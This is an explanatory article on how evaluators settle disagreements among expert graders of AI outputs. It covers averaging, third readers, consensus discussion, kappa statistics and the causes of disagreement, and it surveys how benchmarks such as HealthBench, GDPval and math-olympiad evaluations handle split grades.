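# Adjudicating disagreement among expert graders of AI outputs

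## What is adjudication, and what is it meant to achieve?

Adjudication is any procedure for re-examining a graded item to settle its final grade. AI evaluations use it because many of them depend on experts, such as physicians, lawyers or teachers, to grade a model's writing using a rubric, a set of written scoring rules. Few such outputs come with an answer key, so evaluators commonly have two or more experts grade each item independently, and then must decide what to do when the grades differ. Examination boards, clinical trials and radiology departments faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and most adjudication procedures come from them.

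Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a child's fever. Everything in the answer is true, but it doesn't say when to take the child to a doctor. Two physicians grade the answer on a scale from 1 to 5. One gives it a 4, while the other gives it a 2 because she thinks the omission is serious. The evaluation has a split grade, meaning two or more independent grades of the same item that differ.

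Averaging the two physicians' grades takes the least work, since nobody has to read the answer again. The mean is 3, a grade that neither physician gave. Evaluators can instead have a third reader, another physician, grade the answer and then combine the three grades by a fixed rule. If the third reader gives a 4 and the rule takes the median, the final grade is 4.

The two physicians could also discuss their scores. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, raters whose scores differed by two points or more went back to the scenario. They then exchanged scores and written reasons and agreed on a final score, which could be either original score or a third value. Discussion can also take place in anonymous rounds. Several physicians grade the answer, see one another's grades and comments without names, and grade again. Their grades may or may not move closer together.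 Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had panels of radiologists do this over the web.

A senior adjudicator decides alone. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* is a study of AI answers about the records of patients with a blood cancer. In it, a senior haematologist saw the two annotators' answers side by side and could adopt either or give an independent one. A senior physician with the same powers might decide that the missing warning matters and give the fever answer a 2.

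Evaluators also use these procedures in sequence. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists classified each case separately, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. A third specialist made a binding decision on any cases they could not settle.

### Adjudication and aggregation

Averaging differs from the other four because no one looks at the item again. It is a form of aggregation, which combines existing grades by a fixed rule such as the mean, median or majority. The mean of 4 and 2 is 3 whether leaving out the warning was dangerous or trivial. A second look can reveal that the warning was in the last line and one physician missed it, but it can also introduce new mistakes. Using a third reader involves both approaches, because she reads the answer afresh and a rule then combines the grades.

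*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), which deals with datasets for language processing, defines adjudication more broadly, as merging several annotations of an item into one. This includes manual inspection, majority voting, and statistical models that estimate each annotator's expertise. In that literature, "adjudicated" therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone went back to the disputed items.

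### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is whether another panel using the same rubric would give the same grade, while accuracy is whether the grade is right. If a second pair of physicians followed the same procedure and also gave the fever answer a 2, that would be evidence of reliability, but the grade could still be wrong.

Duggan and colleagues designed their study to test reliability. Two separate panels, each of three radiologists, read every chest X-ray and settled their own disagreements without contact with the other panel, and the researchers then compared the panels' conclusions. Another way to test reliability is to give the same grader the same item again later. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls this test-retest reliability and notes that annotation projects rarely measure it.

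Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat consistency as a precondition for accuracy, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the annotation scheme does not suit the data. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives a classroom example in which coders who define student engagement as raising a hand may agree almost perfectly but will miss every engaged student who sits quietly.

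Measuring the accuracy of a grade requires something to compare it with. Sometimes a laboratory result or a calculation will do. Often nothing of the kind exists, and the outcome of adjudication becomes the reference grade, the final grade that the evaluation treats as correct. Adjudication then settles which grade to use, but it does not establish that the grade is true. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which concerns errors in the output of medical chatbots, even recommends treating adjudicators' judgements as one more view of the data rather than as the canonical truth. Whether a single right grade exists depends on why the experts disagreed.

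### Random and correlated errors

Graders make random errors when they get tired, skip a line or waver between two adjacent points on the scale. Different graders make these errors on different items, so the errors tend to cancel when grades are averaged. The mean of four independent grades has half the random error of a single grade.

Graders' errors are correlated when they occur on the same items more often than expected by chance. Physicians who trained on the same outdated guideline will all pass an answer that repeats it. Adding more physicians with that training to the panel will not catch the error.

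If two graders each get 10 of 100 pass/fail items wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 item and exactly one will be wrong on about 18. Those 18 items get split grades, which an adjudicator can review. If the graders instead make the same 10 mistakes, they never disagree, so nothing goes to adjudication and all 10 wrong grades stand. These are concordant errors, meaning wrong grades on which the first graders agree. Each grader is equally accurate in both cases, but agreement is 82% in the first and 100% in the second, so anyone choosing between the panels by agreement alone would pick the worse panel, whose errors never reach an adjudicator.

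This distinction also limits a common defence of noisy grading. *Med-Diet*, an evaluation of AI-written diet plans, argues that random grader error affects all the models equally, and so reduces precision without distorting their ranking. That seems right for error that is random. But the same passage attributes some of the disagreement to the different perspectives of physicians from seven specialties, and a perspective is a stable preference. If most of a panel likes long, detailed plans, the model that writes them gains an advantage, and grading more plans will not remove it.

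### Percent agreement and kappa

Evaluations usually report how far their graders agreed before any adjudication. Suppose the two physicians go on to grade 100 chatbot answers as pass or fail, with these results:

| | Grader B: pass | Grader B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: pass | 69 | 11 | 80 |
| Grader A: fail | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 69 + 9 = 78 items, so percent agreement is 78%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each grader passes 80% of the answers and they would often agree by chance. If they assigned those passes at random, both would pass an item 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%.

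Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is agreement between graders corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.10 / 0.32, or about 0.31. The graders achieved 10 of the 32 percentage points of agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

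The correction matters most when one grade is much more common than the other. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (Bland, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary observer who always gives the same answer. In the table above, a grader who passed all the items without reading them would agree with Grader A on 80 of them, two more than Grader B did, but would have a kappa of zero with Grader A.

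Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the graders, so comparing kappas from two evaluations with different pass rates can be misleading. Bland gives a formula for a simple case in which both graders have the same chance of being right on every item and err independently. If that chance is 90%, kappa is 0.64 when half the answers deserve a pass and 0.25 when 95% of them do, even though the graders are equally good in both cases. Conventional scales would label the second value "fair", the term they use for kappas between 0.21 and 0.40.

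A hundred items is also a fairly small sample. With Bland's approximate standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the table's kappa is roughly 0.06 to 0.57, which ranges from near-chance to moderate agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting such intervals together with an analysis of where the disagreements fall. On a 1 to 5 scale, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 2 as no worse than a 4 against a 3, while weighted versions penalise the wider gap more.

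Even a high kappa is evidence only of reliability. An evaluator knows to check the 22 split items in the table, but the 78 agreed items could contain any number of errors that the graders share. Kappa also loses its meaning when calculated after the graders have conferred. Thomas and colleagues criticise studies whose coders discussed their disagreements until kappa passed a target, because the figure may then reflect little more than habits the coders have come to share.

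### Three purposes

An evaluator might adjudicate the fever answer because this particular grade matters, perhaps because it determines whether the developer must fix the answer before release. The aim is then to get that one grade right, and the procedure should be judged by whether it does. It makes sense to spend an hour of a senior physician's time on it.

More often the answer is one of several hundred in a reference set, a collection of items with reference grades against which evaluators measure models or automatic graders. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an earlier account of the blood-cancer study, the senior haematologist's answer became the reference standard where the two annotators differed, and their shared answer was used without adjudication where they agreed. A few scattered mistakes do limited harm to a reference set, but a consistent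 bias does more. If one adjudicator settles every disagreement and is lenient about omissions, the grades for all the disputed items will reflect that leniency, and an automatic grader with the same leniency will look more accurate than it is.

The remaining purpose is to find faults in the rubric. For this, the disagreement is useful and the item's final grade hardly matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar examination answer that three examiners agreed had reached the correct result. The candidate had applied a good-faith exception in substance without citing its section number. One examiner treated the missing citation as decisive and gave a 1, while the other two gave a 7 or an 8. The scoring regulation permits both readings. A senior examiner could quickly settle this candidate's mark, but the same disagreement could arise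 over the next candidate who forgot the section number. The fever answer may well be a similar case, if the rubric does not state how a missing warning affects the grade.

A procedure can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Averaging grades is a reasonable way to estimate a model's mean score over a thousand answers if the errors are mostly random. But for the single fever answer, averaging gives a 3, which is wrong if the answer deserves either a 2 or a 4. Storing only the 3 also discards the disagreement, which was a sign that the rubric needs work.

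Unlike averaging, discussion can show graders why they disagree. Two physicians who talk for five minutes may find that they read the word "complete" differently. But their grades are no longer independent afterwards. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, repeats a warning that training graders to the point of forced consensus can threaten the validity of the scores for this reason. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* used a majority vote of three experts instead of a formal consensus procedure, because it aimed to compare language models with independent expert judgements.

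Some disagreements don't need adjudication, depending on how the grades will be used. Stemler points out that a grader who consistently scores two points below a colleague is perfectly predictable, and that a statistical adjustment can remove the difference. If the physician who gave the fever answer a 2 grades every answer lower than her colleague by the same amount, and the evaluation only needs to rank models, adjusting for her severity takes less work than reviewing her grades individually. The adjustment doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the answer is safe to show to a parent, because it doesn't show which physician is applying the right standard.

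Evaluators often want more than one of these things from the same set of grades, so it makes sense to keep the original 4 and 2, with the physicians' reasons, alongside the final grade. Later users can average the two grades if they need to, but they couldn't recover the originals if only a final grade of 3 had been kept.

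## Why do experts disagree about AI outputs, and which disagreements have an answer?

Experts disagree about AI outputs mainly because one of them has made a mistake, the item leaves out information they need, the rubric is ambiguous, or they hold different professional views. An adjudicator can find the right grade when someone has missed a sentence. But when two competent physicians weigh the same risk differently, there may be no single right grade, and a procedure that always produces one will hide this possibility.

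### Four causes and their remedies

Suppose the fever answer did contain a warning in its last line, and the physician who gave it a 2 skipped that line. Her grade is a slip, which she will probably correct when someone points to the sentence, and a third reader who reads to the end will not repeat it. Slips can also come from how the material is displayed. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, watched three sleep technologists discuss brain-wave recordings and found that some disagreements ended without further argument once the technologists adjusted the display.

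Or perhaps the parent never gave the child's age. A physician who pictures a newborn will find the missing warning dangerous, while one who pictures a ten-year-old may not mind it. Rereading the answer won't settle the disagreement, so the evaluator has to add the age to the question or tell both graders what to assume. If the evaluator left the age out on purpose, to test whether the chatbot asks for it, adding it would spoil the test. The rubric should instead say what a good answer does without it.

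Even if both physicians know the child's age and see that the warning is missing, they may still disagree because the rubric doesn't specify how much to deduct for the omission. The Thai bar examiners who disagreed about a missing section number had this problem. Someone has to amend the rubric and apply the new wording to every answer it affects.

Even a clear rubric leaves room for professional judgement. One physician may think that sending too many feverish children to hospital does real harm, while her colleague would accept the extra referrals to catch one more case of meningitis. Discussion can reveal this difference, but no further fact about the answer will settle it. Whoever runs the evaluation can choose a policy and write it into the rubric, or report both grades.

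*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences among nine experts who graded AI-generated business proposals. The experts described their criteria in a questionnaire, and the researchers used these descriptions to adjust a small language model to score as each expert did. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the model's scores less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, in which case no rubric will capture a grader's whole standard. The evidence is weak, because the experts filled in the questionnaire after grading and the adjustment method may have made poor use of the text.

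### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

When graders split, their grades alone don't show why, so it is hard to know how common each cause is. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to measure this for HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether one chatbot response met one rubric criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing a response with a criterion, and the physicians split on 22.5% of them. They marked 77% of the criteria as met. Assuming two graders per case, each with that pass rate, kappa is about 0.36.

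To see where the variation lay, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each label as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and fitted a model of this form:

label = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect measures how lenient a physician is across all cases, and it accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels. The criterion effect measures how easy a criterion is to meet, and it accounted for 15.8%. Neither effect accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

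The small physician share means a few harsh or lenient graders did not cause most of the splits. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A statistical adjustment for severity would therefore achieve little here.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% of the variance as noise in the physicians' judgement, but their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes ordinary differences in quality between responses. Even if the physicians had agreed on every case, some responses would have met a given criterion while others failed it, and the remainder would have included that variation. A rough calculation separates the physicians' disagreement from the differences between responses. For a pair of graders, the average variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, which comes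 to 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. Physicians differing over the same case therefore account for about 60% of the variance in the labels, which is still a large share but well below 81.8%.

In a separate model of whether graders would disagree on a case, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the measure, so rewriting two or three bad criteria would not remove most of the disagreements. The rubric could still cause some of them, because a criterion can be clear for most responses and ambiguous for one that half meets it.

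Graders split most often on borderline responses. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" labels as a stand-in for quality, and found splits in 38.5% of cases where that share was below half but in only 1.9% where it was above 94%. Part of this pattern arises because they calculated quality and disagreement from the same labels. Two graders who each mark "met" at random with probability p will split with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and under 10% when p is 0.95, so even random labels would produce a similar pattern. When the researchers left a case's own labels out of its quality score, the share of variation in disagreement that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. The effect remained statistically clear, so borderline responses do seem harder to grade, but by less than the raw split rates suggest.

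### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The most useful finding for evaluators is about uncertainty in the prompt. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the prompt contained. Uncertainty is reducible when the prompt is ambiguously phrased or lacks context, such as the age of the child a parent is asking about, and irreducible when medicine has no settled answer.

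| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a split are the split rate divided by the agreement rate. They are 0.280 / 0.720, or 0.39, with reducible uncertainty and 0.132 / 0.868, or 0.15, with no uncertainty, for an odds ratio of about 2.55. Medical ambiguity made almost no difference to the odds. Physicians who don't know which of two treatments is better can still agree that a good response should say so.

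This is weak evidence that evaluators could remove much of the disagreement by filling in missing details. The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed on a case. The comparison is also observational, because nobody gave the same physicians the child's age to see whether they then agreed. Prompts with missing context may be harder to grade for other reasons.

The data have other limits. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so most splits were one against one, with no majority to examine. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the remainder comes from stable differences of opinion about particular cases and how much from physicians who would have changed their own answer the next day. The second share could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2017 study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who reread biopsies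 showing atypia (abnormal-looking cells) matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Testing separate remedies

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, collected the kind of data that HealthBench lacks. They asked crowd workers to rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. Each worker marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range meant that the worker was unsure, and Chen and Zhang called the average width the item's ambiguity. Narrow ranges in different places meant that the workers were each sure but disagreed with one another. The disagreement score measured how little the ranges overlapped, after adjusting for the overlap expected by chance for ranges of that width.

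New groups of workers then rated the same items with one of two remedies. The first was context, either an example sentence for each word or the comment to which a toxic-looking comment was replying. For the second, separate workers discussed items they had rated differently and proposed general guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which the researchers added to the instructions. Chen and Zhang call this remedy deliberation, but the people who gave the new ratings had not deliberated, so the experiment in effect tested whether discussion can improve a rubric.

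Each remedy reduced the problem it was meant for. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each tenth contains only five of the 50 items, though, and items picked for their extreme scores usually look less extreme on a second measurement, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Comparing the remedies provides a partial check, since the mismatched remedy produced no significant reduction on the same items.

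Applying a remedy to every item worked less well. Adding context lowered average ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by about 2% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. Neither rise met the researchers' threshold for significance. Guidelines had no significant effect across the full set. On the word pairs with the most disagreement, they made workers less sure of their own ratings, perhaps because they suggested kinds of similarity that the workers hadn't considered. Chen and Zhang then simulated applying each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

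Crowd workers rating short texts differ greatly from physicians grading medical advice, so the percentages probably won't carry over, but the method of asking for a range might. If the two physicians had marked 2 to 4 and 3 to 5 for the fever answer, both would accept a 3 or a 4, and an adjudicator would have little to settle. If they had marked exactly 2 and exactly 4, an evaluator would know to examine the rubric or their professional views.

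### Resolvable and irresolvable disagreements

Letting graders try to settle a disagreement can also help show whether it has an answer. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested this with crowd workers in small online groups. Some groups judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, a task with a written definition. After two rounds of discussion, each worker could choose either label or a third option, "irresolvable", so nobody had to pretend to agree. A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

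Workers also chose the causes of their disagreements from a list, and disagreements were less likely to be resolved when they chose a subjective case, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. The regression results imply that the odds of resolving a case were about a ninth as high if everyone in a group called it subjective as if nobody did, and about a quarter as high for fuzzy definitions and for contradictory evidence. But workers gave these causes after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because the discussion had failed. The type of task made no significant difference. Some sarcasm disputes ended as soon as a worker reread the review, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that every disagreement on a subjective task is irresolvable.

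In the 2019 sleep study, Schaekermann and colleagues measured how often experts could resolve their disagreements. After early sessions with three technologists, they recruited 36 more participants, most of them registered sleep technologists, and divided them into 12 panels of three. Each panel classified one patient's night of sleep, in 30-second windows, into five stages. All three experts agreed on 56% of the 10,349 windows. The experts on each panel then took turns reviewing its disputed windows, 4,543 in all. Each expert saw the panel's grades and reasons without names and had to cite at least one rule from the classification guidelines. After all three had taken a turn, the panels agreed on 2,876 of the disputed windows and still disagreed on 1,667, or 37%.

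The experts left 37% of the disputes unresolved, even though they were trained and had a structured review process and a detailed rule book. Each expert made only one review pass, so the expert who went first could not respond to what the others wrote later. A longer exchange might have settled more disputes, so the 37% doesn't measure how many have no answer. The resolved cases may also include wrong grades, because the experts may have yielded to one another and the study had no independent record of the true sleep stage. Rubrics for chatbot answers are usually much looser than sleep-staging rules, so discussion probably won't settle every split grade in an AI evaluation.

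### When several grades are defensible

The graders so far have each had one grade in mind, but a physician who reads the fever answer might think a pass and a fail are both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from disagreement between graders because a single grader can experience it.

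Most evaluations use forced-choice grading, in which the grader must pick one option. In response-set grading, she selects every option she considers reasonable. Suppose ten physicians grade the fever answer under forced choice, and six pass it while four fail it. The four may believe that passing it would be wrong, or they may have been torn and settled on a fail. The forced-choice grades are the same either way. Under response-set grading, six physicians would select "pass" if the four believed it was wrong, and all ten would if the four were torn.

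Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced-choice grades alone unless the task tells graders what to do when more than one option seems reasonable. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both a pass and a fail are defensible.

Requiring graders to pick one label can mislead evaluators who use human grades to choose a language-model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Suppose people who would accept either label for a comment usually answer "not toxic", while a judge that would also accept either usually outputs "toxic". The judge will seem to disagree with people even though it accepts the same labels. Another judge might closely match people's forced choices while accepting quite different sets of labels.

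Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when they used human forced choices as the benchmark, but Mistral Small ranked first when they used response sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also 30% less consistent than Mistral Small with people's decisions about which comments to filter out.

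However, the researchers never collected response sets from the human raters. They used existing datasets that contained only forced choices, so they assumed how often a person who chose one option would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of assumptions, based on how often the language models accepted both options. The reversal therefore shows how badly forced choice could mislead an evaluator, but not that it misled anyone about these raters. The models date from 2024, and rating comments for toxicity takes less specialist knowledge than grading medical or legal advice, but the mathematical point still applies to experts.

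The easiest remedy is to tell graders what to do when they are torn between answers. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend response sets, though these may take graders more effort. An evaluator who already has many forced-choice grades can collect both forced-choice grades and response sets for a small sample, then use that sample to estimate response sets for the remaining items. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

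### Reporting the distribution or settling on one grade

If some disagreements have no single answer, an evaluation could report how the grades were distributed instead of combining them into one. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) make the philosophical case for this in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified removal of relevant disagreement when people build or evaluate an AI system. Majority voting can discard the view of the person who knows most. If four general physicians pass the fever answer and a specialist in childhood infections fails it, the final grade is a pass and her objection goes unrecorded. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that losing such views harms both accuracy and fairness, on complex objective tasks as well as subjective ones.

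There is also a practical argument for keeping all the grades. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that a single settled grade makes a model that sided with a minority of physicians look the same as one that was plainly wrong. With all the grades, a benchmark can report performance separately on agreed and contested cases.

Two grades give a very poor estimate of how expert opinion is distributed, though. If 90% of physicians would pass an answer, two chosen at random will still disagree 18% of the time, and if only half would pass it, two will agree half of the time. An evaluator can't use one pair of grades to distinguish these cases, so anyone who wants to report distributions needs more graders, at least for a sample of the items.

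The main objection is that many uses of a grade require a decision. A developer has to decide whether to release the chatbot, and a content filter has to show or hide each comment. Chen and Zhang accept that systems can use uncertain labels, but say that people who have to make decisions often need to reduce the uncertainty first. A developer who learns that 60% of physicians would pass the fever answer still has to decide whether that is enough to release the chatbot.

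Guerdan and colleagues offer a way to reach a definite pass or fail without claiming that the graders agreed. The evaluation stores the share of graders who consider each option reasonable, and whoever uses the grades sets a threshold. With the same data, a developer might block any answer that at least 20% of physicians consider unsafe, while a researcher comparing models might use 50%.

Choosing a threshold of 20% rather than 30% is as much a matter of judgement as the grades were, and someone must justify it. Counting grades also gives a careless mistake the same weight as a considered objection, but Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only disagreement that is relevant to the task. So it makes sense to correct slips and supply missing information before applying a threshold to the remaining grades. If the physician who gave the fever answer a 2 missed its last line, her original grade should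 stay in the records but not count towards the 20%.

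## What do published evaluations of AI outputs do with split grades?

Several of the best-known expert-graded evaluations average split grades, take the majority, or leave the splits as they are, without adjudicating. Only a few evaluations send split grades to someone else to settle. The methods section usually covers the rule in a sentence or two, but the rule can determine which of two models scores higher.

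### Medical evaluations

HealthBench keeps split grades instead of sending them to a third reader. The dataset that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed records each physician's judgement separately. The splits can stay unresolved because the physicians' grades don't determine the models' scores. A language-model judge applies the rubric, as *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, describes, and the physicians' grades are used to check the judge. The splits limit how well any judge can do on that check, because when two physicians disagree, the judge has to contradict one of them. With 22.5% of cases split, nearly all of them one against one, even an ideal judge could match only about 89% of the individual judgements.

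*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, separates split cases from the rest. Cases that meet a threshold of physician agreement go into a "consensus" set. Cases with substantial disagreement go into an "ambiguous" set, which keeps the spread of the physicians' judgements so that researchers can compare it with the spread of a model's answers. Of the 369 HealthBench conversations in the benchmark, 61 are ambiguous, and another 58 are in the consensus set but fall on the boundary between two levels of urgency. The main accuracy score covers only the remaining 250 clearer cases, about two-thirds of the conversations.

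In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently judged a model's responses to 159 items, and the majority vote on each criterion became the reference label for testing an automatic grader. Three pass/fail votes always produce a majority, so this method needs no adjudicator and no rule for when to call one in. It also treats a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote.

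The myeloma study did use an adjudicator, although its experts wrote reference answers instead of grading the AI's answers. Two of four oncologists answered each of 500 questions about patients' records, and they could abstain if the records did not support an answer. They agreed on 326 questions. Both abstained on 29, which the researchers dropped. The other 145 went to the senior haematologist, who had the patient's records, both answers, the documents each oncologist had cited and any comments. If only one oncologist had abstained, the haematologist still checked the other's answer. The haematologist abstained on two questions, which the researchers also dropped, leaving 469.

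The haematologist also classified the disagreements, which few evaluations do. According to *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, the two answers were interchangeable in 39% of the 143 cases that adjudication settled. In another 36%, one oncologist had made a mistake that would not have changed a clinical decision. Only 8% involved different conclusions with different consequences for treatment. The rest were mostly ambiguous questions, abstentions and differences in the level of detail. Without this classification, the oncologists' failure to agree on 35% of the questions would probably seem much more serious. But the classification is one person's view, and the same haematologist had drafted the questions and settled the disagreements.

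### A vote that includes the tested models

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined two datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each summary has a label, derived from three experts' judgements, that records whether it contains a hallucination, meaning a statement that the source article does not support. The researchers compared this label with the verdicts of the two language models they were testing, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and flagged the summary for adjudication unless the label and both verdicts agreed. They flagged 41 of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval, but adjudicated only the first 100 of those flagged in SummEval.

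Two of the researchers, both computer scientists, adjudicated. They first worked separately, each seeing the dataset label, both models' reasons and any passage a model had marked as unsupported. They agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS-C summaries and 83% of the SummEval ones, then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, they used the majority label among the dataset's, the two models' and their own two.

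The two adjudicators' labels cancel out in the vote because there are only two possible labels and each adjudicator has chosen a different one, so the outcome depends on the dataset label and the labels from the two models under test. If the dataset label is "consistent" but both models report a hallucination, the hallucination label wins 3–2 with one adjudicator's vote, and both models now count as correct. If the models disagree with each other, the dataset label wins 3–2 and nothing changes. The vote can therefore raise both models' accuracy or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it, whatever the article says.

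The vote settled at most 5 labels in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval, since the adjudicators agreed on the rest before any discussion. On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 4.25 percentage points (10 summaries) and Gemini's by 8.51 points (20 summaries), so the vote cannot account for all of the improvement. The models could also have influenced the result before the vote, because the adjudicators read the models' reasons but had none from the original experts. A third human adjudicator could have broken the remaining ties without giving the tested models a vote.

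### Professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare models' work with that of human professionals. For each of 220 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document, an expert saw the two versions without labels and picked the better one or called a tie. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Each comparison counts toward a win rate, so a 2–1 split counts as two wins and one loss.

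The experts' average agreement was 70.8%. Each grade is 1 if the expert prefers the model's version, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and agreement between two experts is 1 minus the absolute difference between their grades. Unlike the usual percent agreement, this measure gives half credit when one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Two experts who picked winners by coin toss would average 50%, so the win rates reflect a lot of disagreement.

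Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were, using attempts that had lost to the human version. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's version was better. The researchers used these ratings to describe the failures, but based the win rates on the original comparisons.

Split grades are rare in *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks. Three human raters judged whether each output met each criterion, and they were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria. *MKA* describes this as expected, because the criteria are factual checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance or a required field is present. With so few splits, any sensible rule for resolving them would give nearly the same result.

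*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) also used three graders, all experienced in grading at business schools, but each wrote a separate rubric before grading the models' answers to business cases. They often gave the same answer different partial credit. The researchers did not require an automatic grader to match any one grader's score exactly. Graders who apply different criteria would plausibly produce more split grades, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scales, so the rubrics may not explain the whole contrast.

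### Mathematical proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) averaged the judges' grades in *Proof or Bluff?*. Two of four judges independently graded each AI-written proof for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad out of seven points, using a scheme the team had prepared. All four had first graded three problems from the previous year's contest to clear up misunderstandings. The judges recorded their reasons for any partial credit, but the final score was the mean across judges and attempts. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) also used two independent judges per proof in *MathArena*, for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and refer readers to the earlier paper for the rest of the procedure.

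OpenAI used a different rule when it claimed a gold-medal score on the same IMO problems. According to its announcement, reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog, three former IMO medallists independently graded each proof, "with scores finalized after unanimous consensus". This could mean that all three gave the same grades from the start, or that they discussed their differences until they agreed. Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the claim can't be verified because the graders did not follow the official IMO guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*

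The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, which Scientific American gives as the minimum for gold, so the choice of rule mattered. If one of the three medallists had taken a single point off one proof, the mean total would have been 34.67, just short of gold, but the median would still have been 35. Under the consensus rule, the result would have depended on which side persuaded the other.

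*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 AI-written proofs of research-level problems much as a journal would. Two or three specialists refereed each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The referees could ask one another clarifying mathematical questions but had to make their own judgements. An editorial board then read the reports and chose one verdict per proof without following a formula, so a well-argued objection from one referee could in principle outweigh two favourable ratings.

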